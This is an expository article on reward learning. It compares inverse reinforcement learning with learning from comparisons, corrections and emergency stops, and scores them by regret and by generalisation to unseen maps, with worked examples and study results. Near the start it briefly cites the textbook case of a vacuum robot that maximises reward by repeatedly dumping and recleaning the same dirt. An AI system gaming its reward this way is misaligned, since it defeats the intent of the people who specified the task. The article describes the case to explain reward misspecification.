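# Regret and generalisation when machines learn from human feedback or by inverse reinforcement learning

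## The two approaches and how they are scored

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants and plans its behaviour accordingly. It represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better situations or actions. Engineers can also write reward functions by hand, but a sensible-looking rule often fails once a machine tries to maximise the reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so earns the most by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

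Machines learn from people in two main ways. In standard inverse reinforcement learning (standard IRL), a person performs the task, and the machine searches for a reward function under which that performance is optimal or nearly optimal. In learning from feedback, the machine acts or proposes ways of acting, and the person responds by choosing the better of two attempts, improving a poor one, stopping the machine or taking over the controls. Researchers compare the results by regret, the value a machine loses by acting on what it has learned, and by generalisation, the extent to which regret stays low on maps, roads and layouts that were not in the training. Most of the evidence comes from simulated navigation and driving, where the experimenter writes the true reward function and can compute the loss exactly.

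### Decision processes, policies and values

Both approaches describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of sets of states and actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process.

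The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E( R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … )

Most work in this field assumes that the reward is linear in features, meaning quantities the machine can measure, such as minutes elapsed or metres of rough road. If φ(s, a) lists the features and w lists a weight for each, then

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The machine is given the features and has to learn the weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is also a weighted sum, V(π; w) = w · μ(π), where the feature counts μ(π) contain the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two policies with the same feature counts are therefore equally good whatever the weights. The linear form also explains why people expect a learned reward to generalise to new environments. A new map changes the transitions and the best route,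 but w stays the same if the person's priorities do.

### Standard IRL: a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration is a trajectory the person produces to show the task. The most direct way to use one is behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy the action the person took in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts cloning with IRL using the example of a robot driving across a city. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection and then fail at one the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot infers what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and plans new routes that share those features.

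The inference rests on an inequality. If the demonstrator's policy π(D) is the best one under the true weights, then

w · μ(π(D)) ≥ w · μ(π) for every other policy π

Many weights pass this test. Setting every weight to zero always passes, because all policies then tie. The set of reward functions consistent with everything the person has shown or said is called the feasible reward region, and its size is the reward ambiguity. Researchers usually cap the length of w at 1, since otherwise the region would extend forever. The three common forms of standard IRL differ in how they handle the reward functions in this region.

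Maximum-margin methods pick the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 version, as described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights, of length at most 1, that maximise the demonstrator's smallest lead over the policies found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the lead drops below a small tolerance ε. It then returns the policy whose feature counts best match the demonstrator's. If the two sets of counts differ by at most ε, the policy's value is within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights of length at most 1. This guarantee covers only the policy in the demonstration's environment, not the weights, which are needed to plan in a new environment. A later variant, maximum margin planning, requires a wider margin over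 policies that differ more from the demonstrator's, and allows violations with a penalty. Allowing violations helps when the demonstrator is imperfect, because there may then be no nonzero weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every other policy.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, treats the demonstrator as noisy. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrated feature counts on average. The method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to nothing further. In a deterministic environment it has the form

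P(ξ | w) ∝ exp( w · Φ(ξ) )

where Φ(ξ) is the discounted feature total of the trajectory ξ. Where chance affects the outcome of actions, the formula also includes the transition probabilities. The learner then chooses the w that makes the observed demonstrations most probable.

Bayesian IRL declines to pick a single answer at the learning stage. It begins with a prior distribution over weights and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations D. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the usual likelihood, a product over every demonstrated pair of state and action:

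P(D | w) = Π exp( β Q(s, a; w) ) / Σ exp( β Q(s, b; w) )

Here Q(s, a; w) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all actions b available in that state, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. A sampling algorithm draws weight vectors from the posterior distribution. To choose the machine's policy, Trinh and colleagues use the best policy for the single most probable reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that will receive no further information does best, in expectation, by maximising reward under the posterior mean.

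All three forms assume that the demonstrator does the task well or fairly well, and acts as if no learner were watching. A person who wants to teach may act differently.

### Learning from feedback

Comparisons require the least skill from the person, who sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The two trajectories can start from different states. In a correction, the machine produces a trajectory and the person then supplies an improved version from the same starting state. In an emergency stop, the person halts a trajectory partway through.

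In an intervention, the expert takes over the controls while the machine is acting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes methods in which the expert steps in when necessary, or the machine asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. The expert's actions are then added to the training data and the machine is retrained. These methods update the policy directly and need no reward function. Learning from feedback can therefore produce either reward weights, which let a machine plan afresh on a new road, or a policy, which depends on the new road resembling the ones it was trained on.

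Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations and feedback on a common footing. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, where every option corresponds to some trajectory. The probability that the person chooses option c rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | w) = exp( β r(c) ) / Σ exp( β r(c′) )

In this formula r(c) = w · Φ(c) is the total reward of the trajectory behind option c, the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. If one of two trajectories is better by 1 unit of reward, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal description of someone whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. The signals differ only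 in their options:

| Signal | Options open to the person | What the choice implies if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory available from the starting state | The demonstrated trajectory earns at least as much as any other |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen one earns at least as much as the other |
| Correction | The machine's trajectory and the improved one | The improved one earns at least as much |
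| Emergency stop | Letting the trajectory run, or halting it and staying put for the remaining time | Halting earns at least as much as carrying on |

As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a linear constraint w · ( Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻) ) ≥ 0, where ξ⁺ is the preferred trajectory and ξ⁻ is the rejected one. Each constraint rules out the weights on one side of a hyperplane, and the feasible reward region is the set of weights that satisfy every constraint. A demonstration provides many constraints at once because it is preferred to many alternatives. When β is finite, no weights are ruled out completely. The learner instead multiplies the probabilities of all the signals, possibly with a different β for each type, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

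Some researchers apply the model to a whole demonstration, while others apply it to each action, with Q in place of r, as in Bayesian IRL. Jeon and colleagues also model physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot arm at one moment and the machine infers the smooth deformation of the whole path that the push implies. When nobody has shown the person the option set, researchers have to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. The same is true of β, though most simulations set it to the value that generated the data.

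### Regret and its variants

Write π(w) for the best policy under the true weights w, ŵ for the learned weights, and π(ŵ) for the policy the machine adopts because of them. Then

regret = V( π(w); w ) − V( π(ŵ); w )

Both terms use the true weights, which are those of the person's reward function. The machine's estimate of the weights affects regret only by determining which policy it follows, so a machine with badly wrong weights has zero regret if it happens to behave optimally.

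Raw regret has awkward units. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no decision, yet it turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out. A threshold such as "regret below 0.5" then has no fixed meaning. For this reason Trinh and colleagues divide by the gap between the best policy and one that acts uniformly at random:

normalised regret = ( V( π(w); w ) − V( π(ŵ); w ) ) / ( V( π(w); w ) − V( random; w ) )

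A value of 0 means the machine acts optimally, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. Values above 1 are possible because a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues use the same formula for evidence from comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

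Other researchers normalise differently. The power-seeking work divides regret by the gap between the best and the worst policy, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), on learning a person's priorities from choices between pairs, divides the average regret over many decisions by the average best-to-worst range over the same decisions, so low-stakes decisions count for little. Scores from studies with different denominators cannot be compared directly.

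Held-out regret measures generalisation. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, average the regret over N environments that played no part in training:

held-out regret = (1/N) Σ ( Vₖ( πₖ(w); w ) − Vₖ( πₖ(ŵ); w ) )

The subscript k marks the environment. The machine plans from scratch in each environment using the same learned weights ŵ, while w stays fixed. If the planner works, a high score therefore means that the learned weights give the wrong result for some choice that never came up in the training environments.

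The measures so far judge a learner once its lessons are over. Cumulative regret also charges for mistakes along the way. If the machine follows policy πₖ in round k, then over K rounds

cumulative regret = Σ ( V( π(w); w ) − V( πₖ; w ) ), summed over k = 1, …, K

with each value measured from that round's starting state. The formula comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, where *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound* (2023) is one recent example of its use. A machine that loses 1 unit in each of its first ten rounds and nothing afterwards has a cumulative regret of 10 and a final regret of 0. If the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a coarser tally: they count the tasks on which the machine surprises the person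 by acting suboptimally.

Nobody knows w for a real person, so experimenters can't compute any of these quantities directly. They either simulate the person or estimate the regret from the learner's own posterior.

### A worked example: three starts and a new map

Suppose a person chooses routes by time and comfort. The reward for a trip is the negative of its length in minutes, minus c for each rough stretch of road. The true value of c is 3, so the person would accept three extra minutes to avoid one rough stretch. The machine is given the form of the reward but has to learn c. There is no discounting.

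| Place | Route | Minutes | Rough stretches | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start A | Paved | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Start A | Rough | 6 | 2 | −12 |
| Start B | Only route | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Start C | Only route | 4 | 1 | −7 |
| New map | Paved | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| New map | Rough | 6 | 1 | −9 |

From start A, the person takes the paved road, so the machine infers that 10 is less than 6 + 2c, which means c is greater than 2. Demonstrations from B and C add no information about c, because the person has only one route from each and would take it for any c. Even if all three demonstrations were repeated a thousand times, the feasible reward region would still include every c above 2.

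A standard IRL learner must still choose a value for c. At start A the paved road leads by 2c − 4, which grows with c, so a maximum-margin learner that holds the weight on minutes fixed chooses the largest c allowed. Maximum likelihood also favours a larger c, because it makes the person's choice of the paved road more probable. Suppose the upper limit is 5. The learner then chooses c = 5 and drives perfectly from all three training starts, with a regret of zero.

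On the new map, it values the rough route at −6 − 5 = −11 and the paved one at −10, so it wrongly takes the paved road. Under the true c, the rough route is worth −9, so the regret is −9 − (−10) = 1. A driver who chose between the roads by tossing a coin would average −9.5, which is 0.5 below the best route. The normalised regret is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, meaning the loss is twice that of choosing at random. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst routes instead would give 1.

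If the person compares the trip from C with the trip from B and prefers C's, the machine learns that 4 + c is less than 8, so c is below 4. Together with the demonstration from A, this puts c between 2 and 4. For every value in that range, the machine takes the rough road on the new map, so the regret is 0 even though the machine has not learned that c is 3. A correction could not have supplied the upper limit, because it needs a second route from the same start, and neither B nor C has one. Larian, Lin and colleagues prove general results about what each type of feedback can reveal.

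The example makes comparisons look slightly better than they are. On its own, the preference for C over B would allow c = 1, and a learner with c = 1 would take the rough road from start A, for a regret of 2. A demonstration on the new map could also have replaced the comparison, because a person with c = 3 takes the rough route there, which shows that c is below 4. The machine's error came from the combination of the signal and where the person gave it.

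If the person sometimes makes mistakes, their choices no longer set strict limits on c. At β = 1, someone whose true c is 3 takes the paved road from A with probability 0.88 and prefers C's trip to B's with probability 0.73, so the probability of both is 0.64. If c were 5, they would almost certainly take the paved road (0.998) but would prefer C's trip with probability only 0.27, so the probability of both would be 0.27. Together, the demonstration and the comparison make c = 3 about 2.4 times as likely as c = 5, whereas the demonstration alone slightly favoured 5. The most likely value of c is about 2.95.

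### Similar weights and good behaviour

An alternative to regret is to measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones. The common measure in robotics is alignment. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) define it as the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. They also measure behaviour by dividing the true reward of the path that the machine plans by the true reward of the best path.

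In the route example, the true weights on minutes and rough stretches are (−1, −3). The learner at c = 5 has an alignment of 0.992, and a learner at c = 2.05 has an alignment of 0.991. The first scores marginally higher but does worse than chance on the new map, while the second makes no mistakes anywhere. Decisions change only at c = 2 and c = 4, so an error in c causes a wrong turn exactly when it crosses one of those values.

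Straight-line distance between reward functions can fail more drastically. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, observe that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make the distance arbitrarily large without changing the ranking of any policies. A very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. This affects how learners should choose questions as well as how researchers should score learners. Many learners select comparisons to determine every weight, and Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this can waste the person's effort because many different weights lead to the same behaviour.

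The measures also disagree in experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored a simulated navigation task across 500 random reward functions by regret, by the distance between learned and true rewards, and by the difference between the trajectory distributions that the two rewards imply. The three scores agreed only weakly, with a Cronbach's α (a statistic that nears 1 when measures move together) of 0.47. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), a method for choosing comparisons cut the reward difference on unseen street maps by 97% against the best rival method, but raised policy accuracy by only one percentage point. Accuracy had started near 90% because the reward strongly favoured reaching the goal, so the learner took mostly correct actions even before any training.

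Weights do deserve their own score when someone will read them as a statement of what the person cares about, which is why *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* reports weight recovery and regret separately. Regret also has drawbacks. Someone must first optimise a policy for the learned reward, which Skalse and colleagues note takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the optimiser rather than the reward. They propose a distance that first converts reward functions to a standard form, so that any two that rank all policies alike count as identical. They prove that this distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below in a given environment. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) find that most measures for reward learning in human-robot interaction fall into two classes, and that both can fail to show how good the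 learned behaviour is.

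## A small grid world: how much feedback is enough for low regret

In 2025, Larian and colleagues at the University of Utah gave one Bayesian learner four kinds of human input in a simulated grid world and recorded how its regret fell. The learner received up to 15 demonstrations, or up to 40 comparisons, corrections or emergency stops, with one kind of input per run. After each item, it updated its posterior over the reward weights and planned a new policy. The researchers averaged the normalised regret over 20 random seeds. A program generated the human input, and the learner could not choose which input it received next.

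Demonstrations worked best by a wide margin, bringing normalised regret close to zero after about four. Corrections reduced regret faster and further than comparisons did. With comparisons, regret dropped early and then levelled off above zero, so even 40 of them did not yield an optimal policy. With emergency stops, regret fluctuated and never converged.

Much of the difference arises because a demonstration is preferred to many alternatives at once, while each of the other signals expresses a preference over only one. An emergency stop is weaker still, because it gives information only about features along the halted path. Corrections may have done better than comparisons because the task was to reach a goal. A corrected path usually reaches it, while the better of two random paths may still be poor.

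With unlimited feedback, the order of the top three reverses. In a second experiment, on a two-by-three grid with two reward weights, Larian and colleagues generated 3,000,000 random trajectories and computed the feasible reward region left by each type of feedback. Comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. They return to this order, with further proofs, in their 2026 work on many environments. Forty comparisons leave most of the ranking of trajectories unknown, but three million come close to completing it, including for bad trajectories that no demonstrator would ever show.

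### How a learner bounds its own regret

The experimenters could plot true regret because they had written the true reward. A robot in someone's kitchen has no such access. Trinh and colleagues designed a way around this for demonstrations, and the Utah study extended it to the other three signals. The learner replaces the one true reward with many guesses from its posterior:

1. Draw n weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior, given all the feedback so far.
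2. Treat each vector in turn as the truth, and compute the normalised regret that the current policy would then have.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and find the value that a fraction α of them do not exceed. This is the α-value-at-risk, a term from finance for a loss that an investor should exceed only with probability 1 − α.
4. Move slightly further up the sorted list, in case the n samples misrepresent the posterior.
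5. Stop asking for feedback if the resulting bound is no higher than a chosen threshold ε.

Step 4 uses the binomial distribution. Each sample falls below the true value-at-risk with probability α, so the number that do is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the plain estimate is the 950th value in the list, and a bound that holds with 95% confidence is about the 962nd. If ε = 0.3, the learner stops once it is 95% sure that its policy loses no more than 30% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour.

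The route example from the previous section illustrates the procedure. Suppose the driver knows only that c, the cost of a rough stretch, lies between 2 and 5, with all values equally likely. It plans for the new map with c = 5 and takes the paved road. Two-thirds of the posterior lies below 4, where the rough road would be better and the normalised regret is 2. The 95% bound is therefore 2, so the driver should ask for more feedback. Once the person's preference for the trip from C rules out values above 4, the driver takes the rough road. Its regret is then zero for every remaining value of c, so it can stop asking even though c could still be anything between 2 and 4.

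Trinh and colleagues checked the bounds in a 5×5 grid world with four features. The bounds were close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and in almost every grid they were correctly above the true regret. Older guarantees, which use general inequalities about how often the demonstrator visits each state, require far more demonstrations. Under Abbeel and Ng's analysis, a learner would need 64,963 demonstrations to certify a normalised regret of 0.5 on these grids, and about 1.6 million to certify 0.1.

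The new bound is reliable only if the posterior is accurate. If the person cares about something that the features leave out, every sampled reward leaves it out too, and the learner can become confident in a bad policy. Occasional mistakes in the demonstrations do less damage. When Trinh and colleagues replaced some of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones, the learner still judged when to stop with more than 95% accuracy until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

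### Stopping on regret or on certainty

A learner could instead stop when it is sure of the reward. Larian and colleagues built such a rule from entropy, a measure of how spread out the posterior is. They adapted it from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), in which a robot that chooses its own questions weighs the information it expects from the next one against its cost. The Utah version has no costs. It defines confidence as

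confidence = ( Hmax − H ) / ( Hmax − Hmin )

where H is the current entropy, and Hmax and Hmin are the highest and lowest entropies seen in calibration runs. The learner stops when confidence passes a threshold. A third rule stops when the learned policy has not changed for several items in a row.

The researchers scored each rule by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The score falls if a rule stops before the policy is good enough or continues after it is. The scores below are for a 5×5 grid, averaged over a range of thresholds for each rule.

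| Stopping rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Reward uncertainty | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unchanged policy | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The regret rule beat the uncertainty rule for every signal because a good policy does not require a precise reward. After a few demonstrations, many weight vectors are still possible, but nearly all of them lead to the same actions. Under the uncertainty rule, the machine keeps gathering feedback to narrow down the weights, even though this would no longer change what it does.

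The choice of thresholds exaggerates the gap. The researchers tested confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.6, but average confidence stayed at or below roughly 0.25 over 28 items, even with demonstrations. At more than half of those thresholds a typical learner would never have stopped, which lowers F1 whenever the policy was already good. A better calibrated uncertainty rule would probably score higher, but calibrating it would still require finding out which level of confidence goes with a good policy. The regret thresholds ran from 0.1 to 1.5, and any value above 1 accepts a policy that is worse than random.

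The regret rule outscored the unchanged-policy rule except with emergency stops, where it scored 0.05 against 0.07. Larian and colleagues attribute this result to how little each stop alters the learner's beliefs, so that the learner stabilises and ends its training, often with a poor policy. Both scores are too low for either rule to be usable with emergency stops. The regret rule worked well only with demonstrations. Corrections gave lower regret than comparisons but also a lower F1 score, which is possible because F1 measures the decision to stop training, not the quality of the policy.

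### Choosing comparisons by regret

The Utah learner took whatever feedback arrived. A learner that picks its own questions can aim them at the mistakes that would cost most. In 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, did this for comparisons between paths. They define regret as a ratio of costs. If P is the best path under weights w(P), and Q is the best path under weights w(Q), then

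r(P, Q) = cost of P under w(Q) / cost of Q under w(Q)

This is the price of following P when the person really wants Q. The robot samples many weight vectors, plans the best path for each, and shows the person the pair with the highest value of

p( w(P) ) · p( w(Q) ) · ( r(P, Q) + r(Q, P) )

where p is the current posterior probability. A high value means that both paths could plausibly be what the person wants and that confusing them would be expensive. Whichever path the person picks, the robot can discount a costly error.

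Wilde and colleagues compared this method with one that chooses the questions that reveal the most about the weights. They simulated 200 users per task and allowed ten questions each. In a driving task with four features, the two methods finished with about the same results, although the regret method learned faster in the middle rounds and had less accurate weights. With more driving features, the other method made little progress after the sixth question, while the regret method was close to the best path by the eighth in most trials. In a third task, a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 areas that the user wanted it to seek or avoid. The regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, even though both methods estimated the weights poorly.

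The regret method's questions were also easier to answer. In the basic driving task, the simulated user picked the truly better path with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 under the other method. Paths with very different costs are easy to tell apart, so the regret method gets reliable answers without a separate step to ensure them.

Wilde and colleagues then changed the other car's starting position to create five new driving scenarios. A learner's path error in training, meaning the extra cost of its path relative to the best one, correlated at 0.92 with its path error in the new scenarios. The error in its weights correlated at only 0.28. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted path error on new trips. Each of the robot's features described one area, and a trip between new points can cross areas that made no difference to the old trip. Low regret in training therefore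 predicts low regret in new situations only when the same features matter in both. The experiments compared two ways of asking for comparisons but included no demonstrations, so they don't cover standard IRL.

### Choosing demonstrations by regret

Standard IRL can also query a person, while still learning only from demonstrations, if the robot picks a starting state and asks for a demonstration from there. Trinh and colleagues' learner requested an action in the state with the highest value-at-risk, and it needed about 13% fewer states than it did with demonstrations from random states. Any experiment that tests well-chosen comparisons against random demonstrations therefore mixes the effect of the type of signal with the effect of letting the learner choose its queries.

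The state with the highest value-at-risk is not always the best place to ask for a demonstration, because the loss in a run from that state may come from a later decision. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give a two-state example in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner does not know which action is better in either state. Value-at-risk is higher in the first state because a run from there can include two wrong actions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and either state equally likely as the start, a demonstrated action in the first state lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one in the second state lowers it to 1.

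Their own method, PAC-EIG, assesses decisions one at a time. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", here meaning that the policy's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. EIG stands for expected information gain. For every state and every alternative action, the learner considers how much it would gain by switching to that action and behaving optimally afterwards. It labels its present choice correct if the gain is zero, approximately correct if the gain is below ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. If every gain is below ε(1 − γ), the discounted total cannot exceed ε, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). The learner is unsure of the labels, so it asks for a demonstration from the state where it expects to learn most about them.

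The guarantee follows in three steps. If no policy yet meets the PAC standard, there must be a state where the learner's action has at least a δ/|S| chance of being seriously wrong, where |S| is the number of states. An expert would act differently in that state depending on whether the learner is right, so watching the expert yields at least a fixed minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so this cannot go on forever. With |A| actions, the expected number of queries is at most

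4 log(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / ( δ (1 − exp( −β(1 − γ)ε ))² )

The proof allows for an expert who makes mistakes, as long as the learner knows the rationality parameter β. For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 trillion queries, so it is useless as a forecast. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and its main value is the assurance that learning never gets permanently stuck.

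An earlier method, which requests demonstrations wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict, does get stuck. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the simulated expert acts at random, and the method keeps querying the jail without learning anything. PAC-EIG learned an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

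On 10×10 grids with only two possible starting cells, a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero true regret by about the 50th query. Plain PAC-EIG, value-at-risk and a method designed to gain information about the reward all did worse. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, value-at-risk roughly matched the new methods. Choosing queries by regret seems to help most when much of the map is irrelevant to the task. These larger grids also gave every cell its own random reward, so the learned values could not transfer to another map.

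### Counting items fairly

In the Utah curves, a demonstration and a comparison each count as one item. A comparison has only two possible answers, so its answer carries at most one bit. A demonstrated action in a grid with four moves can carry up to two bits, and a ten-step demonstration up to twenty. *Learning Preferences* (2022) makes the same point about comparisons in robotics and proposes that robots compensate by choosing their questions well. Studies also differ in what they count as one demonstration. In the discrete tasks of Trinh and colleagues, it was the best action in a single state. The Utah study describes its demonstrations both as state-action pairs and as optimal trajectories.

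Comparisons, however, take less physical effort than demonstrations, at least with real robots. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied 12 people who answered comparisons on a screen and 12 who guided a robot arm by hand to give corrective demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant in groups of this size. Pressing arrow keys in a grid world takes far less exertion than moving a robot arm, so these figures can't be used to weigh the effort of demonstrations against that of comparisons in the Utah study.

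In the Utah curves, four demonstrations brought regret close to zero, and 40 comparisons did not. As a rough estimate, demonstrations therefore require less total effort if each takes the person no more effort than ten comparisons. If a demonstration takes more than that, the experiment did not run long enough to show which method requires less. The effort of giving corrections also needs to be considered, since the person has to produce a whole improved path, which can take as much skill as a demonstration.

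Other researchers have directly measured the effort of giving feedback. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), a learner for classification tasks chooses questions by the information they yield per second, based on crowdworkers' response times. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) counts a choice between two options as one unit of time and finds that richer kinds of feedback take three to five units. The winner in its simulations stayed the same when feedback was counted this way. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues let a robot choose both the question and the type of feedback to request, and the designer can set how much effort each type is assumed to take. Larian and colleagues list the trade-off between effort and information as future work.

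Types of feedback differ in reliability as well as effort, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* observes that researchers typically assume the same reliability for all of them. Assuming the wrong level distorts the posterior, and therefore the regret bound that determines when the learner stops.

Real people may also teach better than the simulations suggest. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 people to give demonstrations in a grid world and a driving task. On average, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Even so, at the same threshold, the learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulation. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative states to demonstrate, whereas the program had picked states at random.

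## Fifty maps with one reward: which lessons carry over to new layouts

A teacher who picks informative states can help a learner, and one who also picks the maps may help it more. In a study published in July 2026, Larian and colleagues simulated such a teacher. It knows the true reward and gives lessons on a few of 50 small grid layouts that share that reward. Each lesson is a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop. The learner then plans routes on ten layouts not used in the teaching and is scored by its regret on them, called the held-out regret.

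This is a problem in machine teaching, the search for the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner to an answer the teacher already has. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gave an approximate solution for demonstrations on a single map. The 2026 study extends that method to four types of feedback and many maps.

### How each lesson narrows the reward

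The simulated teacher never makes a mistake, so each lesson gives linear constraints of the form w · ΔΦ ≥ 0, where ΔΦ is the preferred trajectory's feature total minus the rejected trajectory's. The types of feedback differ in how many constraints each lesson gives and in which directions ΔΦ can point.

A demonstration supplies the most. In every state s along the way, the teacher's action a must be at least as good as each alternative b:

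w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0 for every action b

Here μ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of features from taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy afterwards. With four actions, a ten-step demonstration yields up to 30 constraints.

A comparison yields one constraint, between any two trajectories on the map, and a correction yields one between two trajectories with the same start. An emergency stop yields one constraint of a narrower kind. Halting at time t means staying in the state sₜ from then on, so the halted and unhalted trajectories are identical up to that point. Their feature difference is

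Φ(halted) − Φ(ξ) = γᵗ⁺¹ / (1 − γ) · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ γᵏ φ(sₖ, aₖ), summed over k > t

Every term on the right comes from the trajectory ξ. If ξ never touches lava, stopping ξ gives no information about the penalty for touching lava.

If the reward has two weights and the weight vector has length at most 1, the possible rewards fill a disc. Each constraint cuts the disc along a line through its centre and discards one side, so the feasible reward region is a wedge. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, and a goal in the top left corner. The teacher's complete policy shows that both colours have negative reward, and that grey's is low enough to justify a detour when starting from the top right corner. A single demonstration from that corner leaves the same wedge as the complete policy, but one from a badly chosen start leaves open the possibility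 that white and grey have the same reward.

### Unlimited feedback and five queries

Suppose the teacher could give an endless supply of one type of feedback on one map. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons would leave a smaller feasible region than any of the other three types:

H(comparisons) ⊊ H(demonstrations), H(comparisons) ⊊ H(corrections), H(comparisons) ⊊ H(stops)

H is the feasible region, and ⊊ means that the region on the left lies inside the one on the right and is smaller. The proofs have two parts. The first shows that comparisons rule out everything that the other types of feedback rule out. Each constraint from a demonstration, correction or stop ranks one trajectory above another, and a person answering comparisons could have given the same ranking.

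Second, comparisons can provide rankings that the other types of feedback cannot. Demonstrations rank the best trajectory from a starting state above the others from that state, but they never rank two poor trajectories or two that start in different places. Corrections can rank poor trajectories, which is why unlimited corrections leave less ambiguity than unlimited demonstrations, as the Utah group had already found by simulation. But corrections only rank trajectories that share a start, so in the three-start route example, only a comparison between two trips with different starts could set an upper limit on the penalty for rough road.

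For the second part, Larian and colleagues assume that the map has at least one ranking that the other type of feedback does not determine, which is not true of every map. If all trajectories start in the same state, for example, corrections can rank every pair and are as informative as comparisons. Ties are another exception, because demonstrations of two optimal routes reveal that they are equally good, whereas comparisons that record only strict preferences do not.

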